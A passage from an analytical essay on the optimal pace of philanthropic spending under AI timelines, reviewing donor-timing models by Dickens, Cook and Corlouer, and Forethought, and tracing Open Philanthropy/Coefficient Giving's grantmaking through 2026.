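| As much as now, for three years | 3 | 8.5% |
| A one in ten chance that it does as much as now, indefinitely | 10 | 5.5% |
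| Ten times as much as now, for three years | 30 | 2.8% |
| An even chance that it does as much as now, indefinitely | 50 | 1.8% |
| As much as now, indefinitely | 100 | 1% |

A one in ten chance that money will still be useful after AGI is enough to halve the spending rate. That small chance matters so much because a donor whose money is still useful after AGI faces a risk of only 1% a year from then on. Only someone nearly certain that AGI will be a deadline for giving should spend 11% a year. MacAskill and Davidson, who reject that deadline, suggest a rate that works out at about 1.4% a year. The formula gives the same rate if opportunities during a three-year intelligence explosion are about 22 times as good as they are now.

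### Dickens's model

The formula assumes that donors can't affect the outcome of AGI, but donors to AI safety hope to change it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) modelled a group of donors who act together to fund research that might make AGI safe. They start with a fixed sum, and once a decade they decide how much to spend on research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Dickens uses a log-normal distribution for both, which has a long tail, so someone whose median date is 30 years away can still think 300 years possible.

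In Dickens's model, humanity survives if donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and the donors then receive value equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. Otherwise, everyone dies and the donors receive nothing. Dickens searches for the spending plan with the highest expected value.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
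| About 2050 | Rises to a peak of about 3% a year near the median date |
| A century away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In Dickens's model, donors should slow down if the median date passes without AGI, because with a long-tailed distribution a long wait is a sign that the remaining wait will be long too. Shorter timelines mean faster spending, but the best rate never rises above 5% a year. Dickens answers "Yes. Maybe." to whether short timelines mean spending more quickly, and says the model is not correct.

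The low rates come largely from the value the model gives to leftover money. Suppose the fund counts as 1,000 units, so its value if humanity survives is the logarithm, 6.9, and the chance of survival is 50%. Spending half the fund would cut that value to 6.2, so the donors would refuse even if it raised the chance of survival to 55%. Few people who worry about extinction would make that choice. The result also depends on the units, since the same donors would accept if the fund counted as a million units. An earlier version of the model left out the value of leftover money and minimised the chance of extinction. Its donors spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions they spent everything at once. Dickens dropped that version because he thought it made the answer trivial, since donors who can use their money only for AI safety should obviously spend a lot on it.

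### Cook and Corlouer's model

Fourteen months later, Cook and Corlouer (2022) reached much higher figures in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%.

Their funder controls all the money committed to AI risk and wants only to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value. The funder can buy research, which covers technical knowledge and skilled people, or influence over the companies that build AGI, which ranges from personal contacts to legislation. Both make the world better prepared. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies three numbers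 and adds up the results:

chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it goes well × discount for other disasters

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates and reports having thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The main ones are these:

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Money committed to AI risk in 2022 | $4 billion |
| Growth of unspent money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% |
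| Discount rate for other disasters | 2% a year |
| Gain from doubling a year's research spending | 23% more new research |
| Gain from doubling a year's influence spending | 15% more new influence |
| Loss of value of past research | 3% a year |
| Loss of value of past influence | 25% a year |
| Influence that a dollar buys, compared with 2015 | 60% in 2022, eventually 2% |

Cook and Corlouer then varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of making it go well. If AGI arrived immediately, it would have a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030 were roughly as follows.

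| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 6.5% |

In the table, a harder problem raises early spending when timelines are short and lowers it when they are long. When the problem is hard, early spending achieves little because preparedness is still on the flat part of the curve. A funder with decades left can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 doesn't have time to save and has to spend heavily at once.

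The best spending schedule brings fairly modest gains. It does 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. With the standard inputs, the discounted probability that AGI goes well is about 32%, so the gain is 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the gain ranges from less than 2%, when AGI is hard and far off, to 39%, when it is near and of medium difficulty. For the middle case in their table, Cook and Corlouer give a gain of 15% in one place and around 30% in another.

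Cook later ran a simulation with uncertain inputs instead of single guesses, looking for simple spending rules that work in many possible worlds. The best constant rate is 4% to 6% a year. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best is about 8% before and 6% afterwards. These figures come from few samples, but they are a better guide than the table for a funder who doesn't know which row or column applies.

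The comparison with what the community was spending is uncertain because Cook and Corlouer's figure of at most 3% depends on their assumption that Open Philanthropy had committed at least a sixth of its money to AI risk. If the true share was a twelfth, Open Philanthropy was already spending about 5% a year.

### Why the two models disagree

Dickens's donors have a reason to keep money for after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer's funder does not. The amount the donors spend in the version Dickens discarded suggests that this difference explains much of the gap between the two results.

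The models also differ in how quickly donors can turn money into research. Dickens assumes that donors can buy any amount of research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting until the decade in which AGI becomes likely. In Cook and Corlouer's model, ten times as much money in a year produces only about twice as much new research. Spending $100 million a year for ten years therefore produces about five times as much as spending $1 billion in one year, and a funder who waits too long can't catch up. Influence also gets much more expensive as more people compete for it, which is another reason to start early.

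Cook and Corlouer's assumption seems closer to how research works, since a new field needs years to train people, but it may exaggerate the supply of good projects. Some commenters on the EA Forum suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for example by giving effective altruism a reputation for extravagance, or that there were not enough projects worth funding. The model excludes both possibilities, because its supply of projects never runs out and each extra dollar always does some good.

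Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest omission is research funded by others. If outsiders do a lot of it, the community's own spending schedule hardly matters. The model also leaves out the possibility that influence could delay AGI, which could be one of the main reasons to buy influence early.

Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for anyone who could direct the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will react, which was why Trammell's own work had reached different conclusions. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal and so behave much like one funder. That claim was more plausible when most of the money came from two fortunes than it is now that thousands of Anthropic shareholders are about to start giving.

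Trammell also found an error that he thought made the numbers unreliable. Cook and Corlouer allow for a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that AGI is about to arrive and can spend much of their remaining money. In their model, spending after the alarm has a different rate of diminishing returns, which makes its value depend on the unit of money. If $100 million goes to research, a dollar spent after the alarm is about a third as productive as one spent before it with money measured in millions of dollars, 1% as productive with money measured in single dollars, and nearly twice as productive with money measured in billions. (This ignores the effect of existing research, which doesn't depend on the unit.) Cook accepted the criticism but has not recomputed the results. The error doesn't affect the spending rates in the table, which assume that there is no alarm. But the reported benefits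 of an alarm, 36% for a short one and 56% for a longer one, are not reliable.

### Spending most after the likeliest date

In Cook and Corlouer's second model, the community has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and money, and it can "crunch" by using them up on work that helps immediately. About 61% of that work is still useful after one year and 37% after two. The community should crunch 5% to 10% of its stock a year if the median date of AGI is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

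In every case the heaviest crunching begins after the modal date of AGI, the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was an argument against the whole model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as the community's resources grow faster than the chance of AGI falls. For example, if resources grow by 20% a year and the chance of AGI falls from 4% in one year to 3.8% in the next, a community that waits has 20% more to use in a year that is only 5% less likely to be the year AGI arrives.

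Starting the heaviest work a few years after the most likely date for AGI is less odd than it sounds, because that date can come long before the median. With a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, Cook and Corlouer's log-normal curve peaks in about 2027. AGI has only a 13% chance of arriving before then, so a community that starts its heaviest work a few years later is still early in most cases. But this explanation depends on resources growing quickly. Cook and Corlouer assume growth of 40% a year, falling to 20%, and a donor whose resources grow at 5% would have to start much sooner. They also acknowledge that under their curve, AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, and that a more realistic chance would raise early spending.

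### What it is worth to know the date

A donor could spend some of the money on better forecasts. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (December 2022), Cook estimated how much a funder would gain from them. He compared a short view of AI timelines (median 2027) with a medium view from Metaculus (median 2039). A funder who was nearly certain of the medium view and then became convinced of the short one would expect to do 40% more good by changing plans accordingly. The gain was 20% for a funder who moved the other way.

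These gains are as large as any that Cook and Corlouer found from replacing the community's schedule with the best one, but they require a complete change of mind. A funder who moves by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing, and even going from 40% to 60% confidence in the short view makes very little difference. Someone who gives the two views equal weight has a median AGI date of 2030 and a one in four chance that AGI comes after 2041, so their best plan already allows for both views.

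If making AGI go well is hard, funders who are wrongly very confident in short timelines have the most to gain from changing their spending plans, because they would otherwise use up money they will need later. But Cook thought the community was spending more slowly than it should under either short or long timelines. If that is right, a funder could spend faster without first deciding when AGI will arrive.

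### Whether early dates deserve more of the money

The models so far treat success as equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. Forethought drops this assumption in its 2026 argument that short timelines are not obviously higher-leverage. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research (the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045) and separates two ways of doing good:

value of preventing an AI takeover = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

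value of improving the future = improvement × chance that there is no takeover

People often argue that a dollar does most good if AGI comes soon, because the risk of an AI takeover is then higher and fewer people are working on it. This argument leaves out how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented. If AGI came in 2027 and donors prevented a takeover, a small group of people might still seize power, because governments would have had no time to prepare.

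MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor each estimated how good the future would be after each date if AI did not take over. They multiplied the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. MacAskill's figures are these:

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
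| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Taylor was more optimistic, with totals of 21%, 27% and 14%, although the four figures behind the last total multiply to 16%. Both gave 2035 the best prospects. An earlier date leaves less time to prevent a seizure of power, and a later one makes it more likely that China will lead in AI, which both think would raise the chance of extreme concentration of power.

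On these numbers, preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. If a grant would reduce the risk equally in either case, the donor should aim at 2027 only if it is at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely as 2035. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may reduce the risk enough more on short timelines to make up the difference. It doubts that this is true of funders, because they would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in so little time. By 2035 they could train researchers and build organisations, and their resources might have grown. At the 10% to 25% a year that the effective altruism movement has achieved, those resources would grow to between 2.4 and 7.5 times their current size in nine years. A slower arrival would probably also give donors longer to hire AI workers that people can still control.

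The estimates deserve little weight. MacAskill and Taylor describe several as illegible guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Their table still shows how to correct the common argument by considering what happens after a takeover is averted.

Money aimed at 2035 can be spent well before then. A young politician who gets a donor's support in 2027 could hold national office by 2035, and an AI safety community in China would take years to build. A funder who accepts Forethought's argument might change what they fund but spend about the same amount each year.

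Cook and Corlouer looked at a related strategy, in which a funder expects AGI soon but saves in case it comes later. In their model, this is only occasionally worthwhile. Success has to be unlikely now but achievable after a few decades of preparation, other disasters have to be rare, and influence has to stay affordable or matter little. If influence instead fades or becomes expensive quickly and research can't replace it, the model favors spending heavily early on, even with a median AGI date of 2050.

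### Giving outside AI

Short timelines could also matter to donors who have no interest in AI safety. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist in their 30s who had pledged part of their income to charity, asked whether to give it sooner. If superintelligence came soon and went badly, the biologist would not be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it went well, nobody would need the help. Both possibilities seemed to favour giving aggressively to global health now.

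For a small donor to the world's poorest people, short AI timelines favor giving sooner. Shares have outgrown poor people's incomes by about 2.6% a year, which is all the donor gains by waiting, before allowing for any risk. A 10% yearly chance that giving becomes pointless is almost four times as large. The gain and the risk are equal when the risk is 2.6% a year, which corresponds to an even chance of AGI within about 27 years. Giving now is therefore better for donors who have shorter timelines than that and think AGI will end the usefulness of giving.

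Cook reached a similar conclusion about large funders earlier, in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, which is addressed to people who want to help those alive today. Timelines affect the choice of project as well as the pace of spending. Suppose one project, such as pain relief, does 10 units of good this year, and another does 1 unit a year for 20 years. Without AGI, the slower project does twice as much good. With a 10% chance each year that AGI ends its benefits, it does only 8.8 units in expectation, so pain relief is the better choice. Saving a child's life fits this pattern less neatly, because if AGI goes well, the child may live to enjoy a far better world, which makes the life more valuable to save.

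Cook also suggested that these funders should be ready to spend everything quickly if they learned that AGI was about to arrive. One commenter thought this response "almost seems like parody", because the funder could try to influence the change instead. Cook agreed that spending everything at the last minute was a bit silly, but thought it reasonable to save less and give faster.

Another forum user advised the biologist to do the opposite and save for a world after AGI in which owners of capital still hold most of the power and animals may not share in the gains. If poor people or farmed animals still need help then, a donor whose investments have grown tenfold could do far more for them. Cook thinks this unlikely. He expects that the most likely outcome of AGI is that humans lose power or die out, and that most good outcomes would look too strange for today's capital to matter much, so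 he advises giving more aggressively. They disagree about B, the same quantity that determines how fast an AI safety donor should spend.

### Which inputs are out of date

Cook and Corlouer's dates need adjusting for a reader in December 2026, because a median AGI date of 2030 was eight years away when they wrote. A median of about 2034 is eight years away now, and the closest match for a donor with that median is the top row of their spending table, with rates of 25% to 35%. A donor whose median is still 2030 has only about four years left, less than in any case they tested. In the simple formula, an even chance of AGI within four years means a yearly risk of about 17%, and a donor who thinks money will be useless after AGI should spend about 18% a year.

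Their estimate of the available money went out of date within weeks. They put the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to Bankman-Fried, and assumed that about 15% of the total would go to AI risk. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted probability of success from 32% to 22%, a far bigger loss than poor timing causes. Starting with ten times as much money raises the probability to 67% and makes a much higher spending rate best. The new AI fortunes could bring an increase on that scale, but only if their owners choose to fund AI safety. The model's funds grow only in proportion to the funder's existing capital, so it leaves out the advantage Kaufman sees in giving before other people's money arrives.

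The best spending rate depends most on when AGI arrives, how hard it is to make it go well, and how useful money is at the very end. The return on unspent money matters less. When Cook and Corlouer assumed that this money grew by 5% instead of 20%, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what the community was then spending.

Cook and Corlouer guessed that money for research after a fire alarm would achieve very little. They expected only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, to have the information and tools to contribute. MacAskill and Davidson expect donors to be able to hire AI researchers in large numbers at that stage. Cook and Corlouer say that anyone who expects this can set high returns to last-minute research in their model, but Trammell found the error in that part of the model.

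## How Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paced their giving

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single large funder of AI safety should spend at least 5% of its capital on the field each year. The closest real counterpart is the married couple Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and relies on grant recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The couple have the final say over their money.

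Moskovitz and Tuna made their main decision about timing long before the dispute between MacAskill and Trammell. Karnofsky's *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) already describes their aim to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes. By 2023 the aim was to give away "virtually all of their wealth", according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna promise to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door".

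This plan rules out a fund that waits for centuries, but leaves open how quickly to give over the next few decades. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, calculated how much a fund must pay out each year to run out by different deadlines. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation runs out in about 50 years if it pays out 5.5% of its starting value each year, in about 20 years at 8%, in ten years at 13%, and in five years at 23%.

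### What the couple gave and what they had

Any estimate of the couple's spending rate is rough, because Open Philanthropy's annual reports describe how its assets rose and fell without giving their value. Trammell put the assets at roughly $10 billion in 2020. Metaculus listed the couple's estimated net worth as $22.8 billion in June 2021. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the assets fell by roughly half during 2022 and had since regained about half the loss. If they stood at $23 billion when the fall began, they were worth about $12 billion at the end of 2022 and about $17 billion in early 2024.

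| Year | Total grants | Assets | Spending rate | AI-risk grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $298 million | $10 billion | 3% | No yearly total |
| 2020 | $271 million | $10 billion | 3% | No yearly total |
| 2021 | Over $400 million | $23 billion | 2% | At least $87 million from July 2021 to December 2022 |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | $23 billion, falling to $12 billion | 3% to 5% | As above |
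| 2023 | Over $750 million | $12 billion, rising to $17 billion | 4% to 6% | No yearly total |
| 2024 | Over $640 million | $17 billion | 3% | $46 million for technical safety |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | At least $17 billion | At most 5% | $157 million for technical safety |

The totals for 2019 and 2020 come from Metaculus. Later totals come from Open Philanthropy, with the 2024 figure taken from its website. The rates for 2024 and 2025 exclude other donors' money, which was about 15% of the total in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. The 2025 rate assumes that the assets have not fallen since early 2024.

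The figures for AI are patchy because the annual reports contain no yearly total for AI risk. The figure for 2021 and 2022 comes from Haydn Belfield, who counted 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million over an 18-month period in those years in a comment on Karnofsky's post. Longtermist grants also cover biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Five of the ten largest were for AI and totaled $87 million. The amounts for 2024 and 2025 are from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and exclude grants for AI policy.

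Much of the change in the spending rate came from the price of Meta shares, which made up a large part of Moskovitz's wealth. In 2021 the grants grew by about half, but the rate fell because his fortune grew faster. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave away a larger share of a shrinking fortune, although it was becoming more selective about what it funded.

Total giving also fell in 2024, while AI was improving quickly. The likely reason is that Open Philanthropy cut its global health funding. It gave the charities that GiveWell recommends $350 million in 2022, decided in 2023 to cut this to $100 million a year, and gave them $87 million in 2024.

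Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (March 2025) that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that would use up the founders' fortune within their lifetimes. If they have about 50 years, an estimated $17 billion would support about $930 million a year. Good Ventures gave roughly $545 million in 2024 and $800 million in 2025, so Berger's description fits 2025 better, unless the founders had less than $17 billion to give.

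### What the research on AI timelines was for

Open Philanthropy began to study AI timelines systematically in 2019, when it set up a "worldview investigations" team to test debatable beliefs that its choice of causes depended on, such as the belief that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that this was much harder than expected, because the questions crossed several academic fields and the researchers could never become expert in all of them. They dropped other questions about AI to focus on whether it could transform the world within a couple of decades.

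In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky lists the reports that followed. One was Cotra's forecast, which Karnofsky later used in *The Most Important Century*. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain, and Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from general evidence such as the history of similar research goals. David Roodman modelled the long-run growth of the world economy.

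These reports were meant to help Open Philanthropy divide its money between causes. Karnofsky called the work crucial for deciding how much should go to longtermist projects and how to choose among them. He did not describe it as a guide to how fast to spend the money.

Open Philanthropy built a model of spending over time for causes that help people and animals alive today, but it paced its spending on AI by judgement. Two of its researchers, Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta, estimated how quickly grants become less useful as a year's budget grows, how fast good opportunities disappear as the world improves, how quickly other donors will increase their giving, and what the assets will earn. Trammell's model uses largely the same quantities. The results helped Open Philanthropy decide to give $100 million to GiveWell's charities in 2020.

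Open Philanthropy spent at a low rate in 2019 and 2020 mostly because it was not yet ready to spend more, and the kind of patience Trammell advocated had little to do with it. Karnofsky planned to hold giving steady while the staff learned how to compare causes and measure the effects of past grants. MacAskill's remark that the movement might be doing the right thing by accident was therefore apt.

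By May 2022, Open Philanthropy was ready to expand. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger planned to double its 2021 giving of $400 million within a year and triple it by 2025. The report mentions Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century* only in a list of recent writing by staff. The annual reports for 2019 to 2025 come no closer to the hinge debate, and none gives an argument about influential times as a reason to spend faster or slower.

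### The pause of late 2022

The plan to double lasted about six months. Meta's shares fell, and in November 2022 FTX collapsed, ending Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. That month Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Karnofsky cited the loss of other funding and the fall in Meta shares, which left less money, and the growth of the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's own rising rate of spending, which meant that more people would be competing for it.

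To end the pause, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They compared the grants in pairs, asking which they would make if they could make only one. They also estimated how much they could spend each year if the money were to last 20 to 50 years and longtermist causes received 30% to 50% of it. They then set a cutoff in the ranking that would keep spending within that budget. Karnofsky estimated that about 55% of the money from the previous 18 months would have met the new standard. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because many good projects had lost their other funder.

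The new policy implied a fairly low rate of spending. Karnofsky wanted a budget that could roughly double before reaching the pace that would exhaust the money in 20 years. That pace is 8% a year, so the budget was about 4%, and a fund that earns 5% a year and spends 4% never runs out. Belfield's count of about $157 million a year is similar, at between 2.6% and 4.4% of the longtermist portion of a $12 billion total. Cook and Corlouer's estimate of at most 3% for the community was therefore not far off.

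Karnofsky knew that, in principle, Open Philanthropy would do better to estimate the good each grant does per dollar and make every grant that beats the worst one it would otherwise ever make. Trammell's model makes the same kind of comparison between dollars spent in different years. But Karnofsky had seen several attempts at such estimates and did not trust any of them enough to depart from his informal judgement.

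In the comments, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why a funder that took recent AI forecasts seriously would plan for 20 years or more, and suggested spending the AI money in five to ten. Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that even someone who expected transformative AI in well under 20 years might reasonably spend more slowly than that. He said extra money could be valuable in a "crunch time", when AI was close and it was much clearer what to do, and that a 10% to 25% chance of AI taking longer was some reason to hold money back.

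He added that he would spend faster if the projects just below the funding cutoff were good enough, but after looking over the ranking he thought they weren't. If a funder is already making every grant it thinks worthwhile, shorter timelines can raise its spending only by making it willing to fund weaker projects.

Karnofsky's argument for saving resembles the one MacAskill and Davidson made in 2026, but he had a different reason for expecting money spent later to be effective. MacAskill and Davidson expect donors to be able to hire AI workers, whereas Karnofsky mainly expected people to understand the situation better. In another piece, quoted in a reader's comment on the post, he said he would consider setting money aside in investments likely to grow if AI became much more capable.

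The collapse of FTX also changed how Open Philanthropy divided its money. Berger writes in his 2024 report that Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, which he calls very wrong in hindsight. When the fund vanished, expected future spending on global catastrophic risks (mainly AI and engineered pandemics) fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes that a field's returns are logarithmic (Trammell's case of η = 1) unless it has better evidence. On that assumption, the loss more than doubled the good that the next dollar would do, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to move money towards reducing these risks.

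Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its spending on AI and other catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find enough good grants. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 made governments more willing to act on AI, and Berger says the rapid advances led him personally to expect larger effects from the technology. He gave this as a reason to shift money towards these risks, not as a reason to spend it by a particular date.

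### Slow, then fast, on AI safety

In 2023 Open Philanthropy mainly hired people rather than immediately giving more money. Its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them had only doubled. Berger thought it had hired too slowly and had too few people to pursue the opportunities that appeared when the public started to worry about AI.

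Outsiders noticed the delay before Open Philanthropy admitted it. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) found only $28 million for technical AI safety in the grants database for the year to October, below the 2022 peak. About 68% of it paid for tests of what AI models can do. The full-year total was $46 million. In March 2025, Berger wrote that this had been too slow and that Open Philanthropy was now "playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Open Philanthropy had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

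In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's technical safety team invited proposals on a detailed list of research topics and offered at least $40 million over a few months. It also simplified how it approved grants. By the end of the year it had given $157 million through more than 200 grants, over three times as much as in 2024.

In Coefficient Giving's letter, Berger explains this increase by saying that researchers could now test ideas about dangerous AI on real models, so the field was short of money and people rather than promising lines of research. This differs from the usual argument about short timelines. In Trammell's model, it raises the scale factor, which measures the quality of this year's opportunities, and would justify spending more even if AGI were 30 years away, whereas a deadline raises the discount rate. Both changes were reasons to spend more in 2025, so we can't tell from the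 increase which mattered more.

The increase probably took Open Philanthropy close to the minimum that Cook and Corlouer recommended. They assumed that it committed at least a sixth of its money to AI risk, which would be about $2.8 billion of $17 billion. Grants for technical safety alone came to 1.6% of that $2.8 billion in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. Including grants for AI policy would raise both percentages, and any growth in the assets would lower the 2025 one.

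In March 2025 Berger called it a "central (and open) question" whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because of AI. The answer would depend heavily on whether anyone could find good projects that could absorb the money quickly. A year later, he wrote that the people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Each year he had half expected AI to slow down, but by 2026 continued fast progress seemed to him the default. Staff had begun planning what to do if AGI arrived soon, but Coefficient Giving was still spreading its money over projects that seemed useful in many possible futures.

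Tuna describes a similar shift in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview published after the name change. For most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health and did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind because evidence of progress built up and she trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument. Her account, like Berger's, is about AI itself and does not draw on MacAskill's or Ord's reasoning about the odds of living at a special time.

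Even so, Berger warned in March 2026 that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year. Starting a new organisation takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than giving more to an existing one, but the new organisation may be able to use much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. If he had to choose, Berger preferred growth in those years to growth in 2026. Pay made hiring harder, because the people he wanted could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. Several staff who had studied AI timelines, including Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, had also left.

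### The billion-dollar grant to GiveWell

The largest change of pace came in global health. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had given them over the previous decade. The announcement, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), calls the increase a one-off surge and gives three reasons for spending faster, in order of importance.

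The most important reason to give now is that Good Ventures and other donors will probably have much more money to give in the coming years. According to Coefficient Giving's modelling, charities do the most good when their funding is steady, so that donors fill the best funding gaps each year. A donor with cash now should therefore spend it before the other money arrives, while saving a life costs less than it will later. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well. This is Kaufman's argument for giving before Anthropic's staff do, on a scale several thousand times larger.

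The second reason is that Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that it would need less global health charity. Shorter timelines are therefore a reason to spend a fixed global health budget sooner, as Cook had argued for donors who want to help people alive today. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, have different timelines but agreed on the decision, which fits with AI being a secondary factor. The remaining reason is that Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and its advisers now deferred to it more.

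The new money depends on what the announcement calls "extremely volatile assets". It does not name them, but readers took them to be shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), published in September, extended the surge through 2027 and explained the forecast, which multiplies the value of the assets by the share that soon goes to charity and by the share of that which goes to global health. All three numbers are very uncertain. Coefficient Giving thinks the new money is as likely to be much larger than forecast as to be small or nothing.

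Those two possibilities do not cancel out. The chance that no new money comes weakens the case for giving now, as it did with Kaufman's charity. If η is 1 and a field's budget is equally likely to grow fivefold or stay the same, a dollar does about 1.7 times as much good this year as next, rather than the three times we would get by using the average forecast. Open Philanthropy has also been wrong about this kind of forecast, when it counted on tens of billions from FTX.

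Coefficient Giving decides what to fund by setting a minimum amount of good per dollar, which it calls its bar. Because its assets fell in 2022, it later doubled the bar for global health, requiring grants to save a year of healthy life for about every $50. In 2026 it halved the bar, returning it to its 2022-23 level of one healthy year per $100. Trammell's model predicts that a doubled budget will halve the bar if η is 1, and Coefficient Giving's total giving is on track to double to $2 billion this year, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

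GiveWell received the extra money because it can absorb it. Many of its programmes are about equally cost-effective, so a small change in the bar moves a lot of money in or out of them. Grants for catastrophic risks vary much more, with some far above the bar and others far below it. That is why money for GiveWell fell sharply after 2022 and rose sharply in 2026, while grants for AI safety depended more on finding and hiring people. So far, the AI boom has most visibly accelerated the couple's spending on vaccines, vitamins and bed nets. One of the first large results was a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest Coefficient Giving has ever announced. Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of it, partly from the new allocation, and GiveWell paid the rest.

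### Reactions to the grant

Most effective altruists who reacted welcomed the grant and argued about what other donors should do next. Coefficient Giving concedes that a further dollar to GiveWell will do less good than in recent years. GiveWell had lowered its threshold earlier in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, which it expected to allow about $90 million in extra grants. Coefficient Giving's new threshold is equivalent to about 4.5 times that benchmark. GiveWell's weakest grants should therefore still do about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's weakest grants elsewhere in global health.

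One commentator, who runs a global health fund and declared an interest, thought people giving a few thousand dollars a year should carry on as before. He argued that donors with millions should now build other organisations that could use the coming money. Coefficient Giving advises donors to keep giving to GiveWell now instead of waiting a year, because GiveWell's charities need to grow before the new donors arrive.

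Others doubted that GiveWell could spend so much so soon. It had granted about $400 million a year in most recent years, and from 2021 to 2023 it took in more than it gave out. If that happened again, a donation in 2026 would in effect sit in GiveWell's account until a later year, a delay the donor did not intend. GiveWell said it hoped to approach or exceed $1 billion in grants in 2026. A single grant for bed nets can use hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes that target more plausible than GiveWell's record suggests.

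One reader assumed that the real cause was US cuts to foreign aid. The announcement does not give them as a reason, though Berger's March letter had said that shrinking government aid was one reason there were more good opportunities.

The sharpest criticism was about concentrated power. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are the two largest funders of this kind of global health work, and they work closely together. Both now depend partly on the same volatile assets, so if AI shares fell, charities that had expanded in 2026 could lose support from both at once. Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself. In September it offered up to $10 million each to people developing ideas for new funds, and $10 million to $50 million or more to funds ready to operate at scale. Among the latter, it preferred those that could later absorb at least $100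 million from other donors.

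## What other funders did

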